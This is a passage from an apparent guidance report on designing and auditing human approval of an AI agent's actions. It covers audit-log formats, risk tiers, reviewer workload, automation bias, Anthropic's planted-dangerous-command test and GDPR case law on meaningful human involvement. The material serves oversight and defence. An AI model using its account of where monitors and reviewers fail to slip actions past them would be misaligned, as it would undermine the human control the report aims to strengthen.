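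One sign of this failure is an approval record that contains figures from another agent but does not refer to that agent's log. The remedy is for every agent to pass on the same action identifier and the source of each figure. Another Internet-Draft on the IETF site takes this approach by linking the original intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

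Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is the most detailed attempt so far at a common log format for agents. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Another mandatory field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, an action that moves money or changes data elsewhere needs two linked records, one of the authorisation, written before the action runs, and one of the result. The draft also recommends that a component other than the agent write the log, except at the two lowest trust levels the draft defines.

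The format has a serious gap for approval records because it has no dedicated field for a person who accepts a proposal unchanged. The nearest is an optional field called "human_override", which is for cases in which a person intervened and should preferably contain a pseudonym or role instead of a name. The format's "approve" decision type is for the agent's autonomous decisions. In the £500 payment example, the agent approves the payment with a stated confidence of 0.97, and no person appears in the log. A client or judge could easily misread that entry as human approval.

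Each session starts a new hash chain with no link to the previous one, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. The draft recommends, but does not require, storing each session's closing hash in a separate system, which would reveal the deletion.

Its account of the law is unreliable. The August 2026 revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act fully applies, although the Digital Omnibus had already postponed the high-risk rules. It places the biometric list in the first paragraph of Article 12 instead of the third, and treats it as applying to every high-risk system. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life-cycle processes.

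The document is an individual Internet-Draft. Sharif, of CyberSecAI, published the first version on 29 March 2026 and revision 01 on 19 August. The revision expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it first. In June, the IETF's status page for the first version listed no publication stream and no responsible area director, the official who would guide it through approval. "Standards Track" on the front page is the status Sharif is aiming for. Every Internet-Draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

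The Agent Audit Trail is one author's draft, not an adopted standard, so a vendor that advertises compliance with it is promising to follow a proposal that may change or lapse. The agency can still borrow from it, especially the separate records before and after an action. It would have to add fields for Lind's name (within the limits of privacy law), what she saw and what she decided.

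## How to choose which actions need approval and test the reviewing

In March, Eva Lind had the draft credit note on her screen for just over two minutes. She could not give that much time to every action if the agent were carrying out 400 a day by the autumn. If the agency still required a member of staff to approve each one, it would have to hire more reviewers or accept that the existing ones would approve actions without reading them. The alternative is to decide which actions need a person's attention, and then check that reviewers give it.

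### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

The usual criteria are impact, reversibility and uncertainty. Impact is the harm a wrong action would do, to the agency or to anyone else. Reversibility depends on other people as much as on software. Lind can cancel a credit note in a minute, but by then the client may have paid the lower amount and closed its books. Uncertainty is the chance that the agent is wrong in this case. A language model's statement of confidence is weak evidence of that, so the agency should look for signs it can check, such as timesheets that contradict the complaint or a recipient the agency has never written to.

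The agency might sort its 400 actions like this:

| Action | Number a day | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| File documents, update contact details | 180 | Runs alone | Staff can restore the old entry |
| Acknowledge applications, confirm interview times | 60 | Runs alone | Nobody can recall an email, but a mistake here costs little |
| Routine client emails; credits up to €200 that match the timesheets | 100 | Notifies | Small sums, which staff can correct the same day |
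| Credits above €200, and any credit that the timesheets contradict | 12 | Waits | Larger sums, or doubt about the facts |
| Emails that promise money, admit fault or go to a new recipient | 30 | Waits | The agency can't take back a promise or a disclosure |
| Shortlists for clients | 18 | Waits | Rejected applicants rarely get a second chance |

Both grounds in the fourth row applied to the March credit note, so it would have waited for approval. The agency may have no choice about shortlists, because the vendor's instructions can require a recruiter to review each one.

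Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many violations arise from a sequence of actions, so sorting actions one at a time can miss them. Reading a confidential database and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email may have leaked the data. At the agency, a client could obtain six credits of €190 in a week, or €1,140, without any of them reaching the €200 limit. The rule therefore needs a running total for each client as well as a limit for each credit.

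Some actions look trivial because their effect comes later. If the agent saves a note that the warehouse client's complaints are always justified, that note influences every later credit. Such notes should wait for approval too.

### Two published schemes

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services, gives companies that build agents a general scheme with three tiers. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specialised one, also with three tiers, for security teams at financial firms.

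| | AWS | Fatouros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | Low-risk, reversible actions run alone | Reversible triage, summaries and look-ups run alone |
| Middle tier | Medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator is aware of them | Medium-impact actions, and those that depend on the agent's confidence, wait for an analyst's countersignature |
| Highest tier | High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval | Severe, hard-to-reverse, customer-affecting or legally binding actions wait for a named approval with a recorded justification |
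| What does the sorting | Rules at a gateway outside the agent | The main agent, which records its reasons |

The middle tier makes the greatest practical difference. Under the AWS scheme, the agency's 100 "notifies" actions go ahead at once. Under the other scheme they would also wait for a person, raising the number of waiting actions from 60 to 160 a day.

The last row matters more for safety. Fatouros and colleagues let the main agent choose the tier from the type of action, its severity, its reversibility and the system's confidence. An agent that has misread a complaint may also misjudge how serious the case is, and so send its own mistake through without review. A gateway with fixed rules avoids this, though it can't react to a case that nobody foresaw. The agency could combine the two by having the rules set a minimum tier that the agent can only raise.

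Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested their design in operation. They plan to accept a score of 0.9 out of 1 for correct routing on prepared scenarios, so a system could pass and still send a few serious actions to the wrong tier. Their scheme handles delayed effects well because anything the system writes to memory that affects its later reasoning needs at least a countersignature.

### Timeouts, escalation and stand-ins

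An approval request needs a deadline, or the agent will wait for as long as the reviewer is away. AWS advises passing an overdue request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a credit note, the safe default is to issue nothing. The agency might give Lind 30 minutes and then ask her stand-in. If neither responds by the end of the day, the request could expire and the client could get a short message that someone is looking into the complaint.

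Waiting for approval can be unsafe. In an example from Fatouros and colleagues, someone who seems to be impersonating a client emails to request a transfer of €184,000. The system recommends holding the payment, but its middle tier requires an analyst to approve the hold first. If the analyst is away, the money may be sent. A hold is easy to lift, so a better rule would let the system place it immediately and require approval to release the payment.

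The agency should name stand-ins in advance. A stand-in needs training, her own login and a high enough spending limit, since someone who may approve credits up to €1,000 can't stand in for Lind on a credit of €1,200. She shouldn't be the account manager who asked the agent for the credit. The approval record should show that the request was escalated, because a manager who receives it late in the day, between meetings, may review it less carefully than anyone else.

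### How many reviewers the agency needs

The daily review workload is the number of actions per day, multiplied by the share that needs approval and the minutes per review. If all 400 actions need approval and each review takes three minutes, the agency needs 20 reviewer-hours a day, which is at least two and a half full-time jobs in a firm of 60 people. Sending 15% for approval reduces this to 60 reviews and three hours a day.

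The three hours are probably too few, because the actions that wait for approval are the difficult ones. If a recruiter needs 15 minutes for each of the 18 shortlists, these alone take four and a half hours. The other 42 actions bring the total to 6 hours and 36 minutes. Properly checking ten of the 100 actions in the "notifies" tier each day adds another half hour.

Averages also don't show busy periods. Suppose 30 requests arrive between nine and ten on a Monday. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each can clear 20 in that hour, and the rest start to reach their 30-minute deadline. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue. If it keeps growing, the agency has to add reviewers or slow the agent down, because a reviewer under pressure from the queue may read less of each request to save time.

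Automatic checks can reduce the number of actions people have to review. AWS suggests a filter that rejects clear policy violations before a person sees them. At the agency, the filter could block any credit larger than its invoice, so that Lind reviews only the cases that need judgement.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a wrong action because of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Lind's March approval may have involved both. She accepted the agent's 40 hours and, with no prompt on the screen to check the timesheets, did not open them.

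*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured the first kind in an experiment with 46 physicians, who answered clinical questions both unaided and with a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. But when a physician's unaided answer was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer only 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

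Physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. They also accepted correct advice more often when it had a citation, 77% of the time compared with 34%. The answers were sorted by whether the advice carried a citation, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the agency's approval screen shows the client's email beside the draft credit, which could make a wrong credit look well supported.

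Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The agency could make checking easier by printing the hours from the signed timesheets next to the hours the client disputes.

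There is also some support for having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Lind would read the complaint, enter the number of hours she would credit, and only then see the agent's figure. This takes longer, so the agency might use it for large credits or for a random sample.

These results don't give a rate that the agency can apply to its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, notes in its review of earlier research that even the effect of time pressure is unclear.

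### What users of Claude Code approve

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent, Claude Code. Claude Code writes and runs software, and it traditionally asked the user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier company figure quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

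A high approval rate could mean that most commands were fine, so Anthropic also ran a test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

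Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would therefore have caught 943 commands and missed 110.

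These figures warrant caution. Anthropic published them to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. It gives no false alarm rate for the same experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that, even if the estimate were far off, a stream of small permission requests would still be a poor safeguard.

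Reviewers may do better with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. In the company's data, users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for the work ahead, compared with 3% of individual requests. This does not prove that they read the plans more carefully, since a plan gives people more to disagree with. Lind might learn more from a weekly list of disputed invoices, with the agent's proposal for each, than from 12 separate pop-ups a day.

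### Green's objection to relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm even when everybody follows them. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concludes from the evidence that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong, which shields the vendor and the managers who chose the system.

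Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and present empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification.

Johann Laux (2023) offers a partial reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Laux accepts that overseers are often unreliable, but wants to design institutions with their failure in mind, as democracies do with officials, for instance through collective decisions and fixed terms. On this view, if reviewers are unreliable, their reviewing should be checked but not necessarily abandoned. Kaptein and colleagues do not address Green, but their position supports a similar conclusion. They regard human approval as one step that a wider set of rules can require, once the agent's actions have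 been checked against those rules and the relevant context is available to the reviewer.

Physicians did better with a language model than without one, so people and AI can work well together. But this comparison measures how much the AI helps the person, while oversight requires the person to protect others from the AI's mistakes. In the trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, physicians with an AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

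Green's demand for evidence is the strongest part of the argument, and it applies to staffing agencies as much as to ministries. If an agency has no reason to think a recruiter would notice bias in a ranking, her approval of a biased one makes it look fairer than it is.

### The Cigna case

A signature on a decision doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the case. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The software compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors. According to former employees, the directors signed the denials in batches ("We literally click and submit," one said) without opening any patient files.

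Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied about 121,000. Each month the directors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna called the test "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no documented history of the deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer overturned the denial and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such a denial, so a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the denials were right.

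Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the allegation that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It says the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. It also says that PxDx only matches codes, without AI or algorithms, and that its medical directors review the claims that don't match.

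Most of this reply is consistent with the reported figures. The 94% figure covers all claims in the process, while the 1.2 seconds applies to the claims Cigna denied. The reply doesn't explain what a doctor can review in 1.2 seconds.

Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, wrote that a congressional committee and the US Department of Labor had opened inquiries into PxDx. Their article, which the doctors' group PNHP republished, also describes pressure on reviewers outside that program. It cites dashboards from early 2022 that gave medical directors four minutes for a request to approve expensive treatment in advance. Colleagues told Day, the doctor in the headline, that they could not do the job well in that time.

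Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that a medical director did decide, because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The court rejected this reading as contrary to the plan's plain wording, because it would let an algorithm decide as long as a doctor "pushes the button". It added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

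The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company also used its records to defend itself, stating that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that it had no such letters for three of the patients. Those three patients had no evidence to the contrary, and the court dismissed their claims about PxDx.

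By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 15 March 2027 for finishing their arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

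The case depends on US insurance law and the wording of particular plans, so it would not bind a court in the EU. But each denial letter carried a doctor's name, and the timing suggested that the doctors had not properly reviewed the claims. Anyone who obtains the agency's approval records can analyze the timing of its approvals in the same way.

### Signs of poor reviewing in the records

For each decision, the agency should first compare the time between display and decision with the time the material takes to read.

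Suppose the warehouse client's email and the draft credit note came to 240 words, which takes about a minute to read. The timesheets for 288 hours list 36 shifts, and checking them at five seconds each takes another three minutes. A proper check would have taken about four minutes, but Lind decided after 2 minutes and 5 seconds. Even if the record had shown the timesheets as opened, she could not have gone through them all. The agency had also planned only three minutes per review, which is too short for this check.

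A single review time doesn't prove that Lind was careful or careless, because she might have left her desk or read the email before the request arrived. Patterns across hundreds of decisions are more informative. If one approver decides half her cases faster than anyone could read them, the agency should talk to her about her workload before it blames her.

Another sign is a burst of approvals, such as 25 separate ones between 16:50 and 16:55, which leaves 12 seconds for each. Bursts often mean that someone is clearing the queue before going home, and an earlier deadline may be enough to fix this. The agency can also compare decisions at the start and end of long sessions, since Anthropic's testers got much worse over long sessions.

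Rejections and edits need more care to interpret, because a low rejection rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 proposals and reject 20, a rate of 2%. The first reviewer's agent made 20 mistakes, and she caught them all. The second reviewer's agent made 100, and he caught only 20. A high rate doesn't prove the reviewing is good either, since a reviewer can reject good proposals.

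To tell the two apart, the agency needs to know how many approved actions were wrong. It can have a second person check a random sample of them without seeing the agent's reasoning or the first reviewer's comments. Suppose 6% of the sample is wrong, which suggests that about 59 of the 980 approved actions were wrong. If the 20 rejections were all justified, the reviewer caught about 20 of 79 mistakes, or 25%. Edits also count as catches if they correct a real mistake, but not if they only change "Dear" to "Hello".

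All of these figures also describe how individual employees work, so data-protection law limits how the agency may collect and use them.

### Planted errors

When mistakes are rare, auditing a sample takes a long time to show whether reviewers notice them. Planting errors is quicker, and AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode for this. AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in the live system could turn into a real one. The test environment should have data and cases like those in real use. The deployer runs the test before the system goes live, and again as training.

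AESIA also sets a demanding standard for catching an error. In its insulin example, the doctor has to recognise the wrong dose, mark it as an error and give the correct one. By that standard, a reviewer at the agency has not caught the wrong number of hours if they reject a 40-hour credit because the client's name is misspelled.

Suppose the agency copies its approval screen into a test system and shows its reviewers 200 proposals, 40 of which contain a planted error. The reviewers catch 28, which is 70%. With so few errors, luck plays a large part, so the agency should report a range as well. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the share caught (p = 0.7), the number of errors (n = 40) and the value z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

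(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The formula gives a range of about 55% to 82% for the share of such errors that the reviewers catch. If the agency had set a target of 80%, this test could not show whether the reviewers had missed it. With four times as many errors and the same 70% catch rate, the range would narrow to about 62% to 77%. The formula also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If one tired reviewer was responsible for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

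The total can hide the most useful finding:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong amount or rate | 15 of 16 |
| Wrong recipient | 9 of 12 |
| Credit that the timesheets contradict | 4 of 12 |
| All | 28 of 40 |

The reviewers are good at spotting errors visible in the draft but poor at spotting those that require opening another document, which is why they missed the error in the March credit note.

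The agency should also count how many of the 160 correct proposals the reviewers rejected, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 40 errors. It should expect reviewers to do worse in real work than in this test, where one proposal in five was wrong, because people look harder when they keep finding mistakes. An error rate of one in 20 would be more realistic, but a test with 40 errors would then need 800 proposals and, at three minutes each, 40 hours of reviewing instead of ten. Anthropic kept its test realistic by using a single dangerous command per session and testers who didn't know what to look for, but that approach takes more participants than a firm of 60 has.

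After the test, the agency might put the timesheet hours next to the disputed hours on the approval screen and run the test again with new errors. Suppose the reviewers then caught 9 of the 12 contradicted credits instead of 4. Even if the new screen made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the agency would need a third round before relying on the change.

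## How approval records show meaningful human involvement under data-protection law

Records of how long a recruiter spends on a shortlist and what she changes are also legal evidence. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a decision about an applicant may be unlawful if no person really took part in it, and the recruitment agency must be able to show that someone did. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk, so it already covers the agency's ranking tool.

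### The duty to demonstrate compliance

Article 5(1) of the GDPR sets the principles for using personal data, such as fairness, accuracy and collecting no more than necessary. Article 5(2), on accountability, makes the controller responsible for following them and requires it to be able to show that it does. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. For job applications, that is the agency. A vendor that only runs the ranking tool on the agency's instructions is a processor.

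The accountability principle in Article 5(2) of the GDPR doesn't mention logs, approvals or names, so the agency can choose its evidence, but it also bears the risk of having none. If a rejected applicant complains that nobody read her application, a recruiter's memory will persuade few regulators. Accountability is therefore a better reason to keep approval records than Article 12 of the AI Act.

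The March credit note is largely outside these rules because the client is a company and the GDPR protects natural persons. The timesheets behind it, however, concern individual workers. If the 40 disputed hours were five eight-hour shifts by five temporary workers, and the agent also took those hours off their pay after issuing the credit, Eva Lind's approval would not cover the pay cuts, because she saw only the client's credit. The agency would need a separate decision about each worker, with its own record.

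### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), usually called WP251, treat this right as a general prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't object. The Working Party was the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Court of Justice has since taken the same view.

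A firm may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

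Losing a job opportunity can be a significant effect. So can a change to someone's contractual rights, which is why the five workers' pay matters. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as a typical case. A ranking tool that rejects everyone below 40 points overnight therefore falls under Article 22, and the agency needs an exception to use it.

The agency may find the contract exception hard to use. The Article 29 Working Party doesn't accept that processing is necessary if an effective, less intrusive method exists. In WP251's example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one position and may need automated sifting to produce a shortlist. The agency gets about 60 per vacancy, which a recruiter can read. Consent is also doubtful, since an applicant who fears losing the job by refusing doesn't have a free choice.

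The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement, which takes place during the decision, from human intervention, which is a review that a person can request after an automated decision. The UK now has its own version of Article 22, but the distinction is just as useful in the EU. Meaningful involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, but later intervention can't, because it is a safeguard for decisions the article already covers.

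The agency should record the automated decision and the human review separately. If the system rejects an applicant overnight on Monday and a recruiter reviews the rejection on Thursday, the record should show an automated decision on Monday and a human review on Thursday. An entry that says only "reviewed by recruiter" would make Monday's rejection look like a human decision.

### What makes involvement meaningful

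WP251 says a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

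National authorities have set out more practical tests for meaningful human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK regulator's draft guidance calls for the person to have real authority, understand the basis for the automated output, and be able to challenge or override it.

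The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025 after a public consultation. Its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives reviewing online job applications as an example. Assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. That is a demanding standard for an approval screen. If the tool scores only CVs and the screen shows only CVs and scores, the recruiter has no information that the tool didn't have. The screen should also show the covering letter, such as one that explains a three-year career break.

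The consultation draft had four chapters, on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. An approval record mostly documents the process, and it is easy to leave out the design. A screen that shows the score in large green figures before the recruiter has read anything may steer her decision, and two years later nobody will remember what the screen looked like. With little effort, the agency can store a screenshot of each version of the screen and put the version number in every record.

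None of these authorities reduces its test to a single field in a log. This table sorts the evidence the agency might collect:

| What regulators look for | What the approval record can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The recruiter's role and her power to change a ranking at the time | Cases in which she changed one and the agency backed her |
| Competence | A reference to her training record | What the training covered, and whether she understands the score |
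| Capacity | Time available and time used; number of decisions that day | Staffing plans and workload |
| Diligence | Which documents she opened, and her reason | Tests with planted errors |
| Independence | Who requested the shortlist and who approved it | Reporting lines and sales targets |
| Influence on the result | The tool's order next to hers | How often recruiters change rankings, and how often they should have |

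The last row is easy to misread, because a recruiter who agrees with the tool can still pass the test. Under WP251, the test is whether she could change the result and considered the case. But if she has accepted 400 consecutive rankings, the agency needs strong evidence from the other rows. Requiring her to change one ranking in ten would make her decisions worse, even though the figures would look better.

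WP251 comes closest to requiring a document in its advice on data protection impact assessments, which controllers must carry out before processing that is likely to put people at high risk. WP251 says the assessment should record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it takes place. The agency's assessment might state that a recruiter reads every application after the tool has ranked it and before anyone receives a rejection. The approval records show whether the agency followed this plan, and failing to follow it would be worse for the agency than keeping to a more modest one.

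### The applicant in 41st place

Suppose the tool ranks 60 applications in November 2026, and a recruiter carefully reads the top ten, moves two of them and approves a shortlist of five. Her approval record is excellent because it shows the documents she opened, the changes she made and her reasons, but she never opened the application ranked 41st.

Under WP251's test, the rejection of this application looks solely automated, because the recruiter had no actual influence on it and considered none of the data in the application. The agency could argue that she made one decision, about whom to put forward, and that the 55 rejections follow from it. Recruiters without software also stop reading once they have enough good candidates, but here nobody read the application because of the tool's score. An approval record for a whole shortlist should therefore list which applications the approver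 opened. Without that list, a reader could assume that the recruiter made 60 decisions when she made ten.

The agency allows 15 minutes for each shortlist, which is 15 seconds for each of the 60 applications. Reading each application for two minutes would take two hours per shortlist. At 18 shortlists a day, that is 36 hours of work, or four and a half full-time recruiters. Checking a random sample of the rejected applications would take far less time and would help the agency judge how good the tool is. It can be a sound form of oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act if the vendor's instructions allow it. But it doesn't solve the problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects each person, because the applicants outside the sample still had no human decision.

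The agency could use the tool to group applications without scoring them, or use it only where recruiters can read every file. If it keeps the automated sift, it has to justify an exception and offer rejected applicants a review. WP251 clearly rules out calling the sift "human-approved" because someone signed the shortlist.

### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank made decisions.

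The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation it couldn't give, while the company that knew how the score worked would have no duties to her under these rules.

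This matters to the agency because it also passes rankings on to others. Suppose it sends a clinic the tool's scores for five candidates without meaningfully reviewing them, and the clinic always hires the person with the highest score. The clinic's manager signs the contract, but under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the agency's scoring may already count as the decision. Even a perfect approval record at the clinic wouldn't help much if it showed only that the manager followed the score. A record of the agency's own recruiter reviewing the scores would help more, along with evidence that clients often choose someone lower on the list.

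In *SCHUFA*, the Court didn't say what share of cases makes reliance "strong". The case also concerned a credit score from an outside company, which differs from a tool that an agency runs for itself. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the ruling a broad interpretation of Article 22 in *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*. Regulators haven't abandoned that interpretation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025, final version September 2026) accept that even showing users particular content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22, notably if it can have serious consequences for them. A job site's choice of which vacancies to show a person might qualify.

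### Uber and Ola: human review that a court didn't accept

In rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a company's claim that people had made the decision. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about automated decisions. Some had lost access to the Uber app after Uber accused them of fraud.

Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that members of a specialised risk team in Kraków then decided whether to deactivate an account. The court of first instance accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. It treated the deactivations at issue as automated decisions with significant effects. In the Ola case, the appeal court also required Ola to explain automated decisions about its drivers, including its use of a fraud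 score.

The appeal court's ruling depended on proof of what had happened in these drivers' cases, and Uber had described only a procedure. The court didn't find that a team in another country can never make a real decision, or that software may not flag fraud. Most firms also have only a description of a procedure. The agency's handbook may state that recruiters review every ranking, but it doesn't show whether a recruiter looked at one particular application on 12 November.

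An approval record from Uber's reviewer in Kraków might have changed the outcome if it had named her and shown which trips she examined, any explanation the driver gave, and why she rejected it. But a record might also have confirmed the drivers' suspicion. If it had shown that she decided four seconds after the software's flag without opening any documents, it would have been the best evidence against Uber.

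The rulings bind only the parties, and a court elsewhere in the EU could weigh similar evidence differently. But the rulings' approach fits Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the controller.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

People subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient.

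The Court held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the controller believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

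A useful answer for the applicant in 41st place might be that the tool gave her 38 points and gave most weight to recent reception work, and that one year of such work would have raised her to 52 points and 22nd place. To give that answer, the agency needs the criteria and the model version from November, which are in the system log. Her approval record adds only that nobody opened her application.

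The Dutch authority has also drafted guidelines on these explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the guidelines distinguish general explanations of the process from specific ones, and explanations are meant to let people check their data and use their other rights. The agency can give the general explanation on its website, but it has to draw the specific one from records of the individual case.

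Article 86 of the AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The two rights overlap but differ on the role of the human:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
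| Effect of meaningful human involvement | The decision falls outside the right | The decision can still be covered |
| Who has to explain | The controller | The deployer |
| What they have to explain | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

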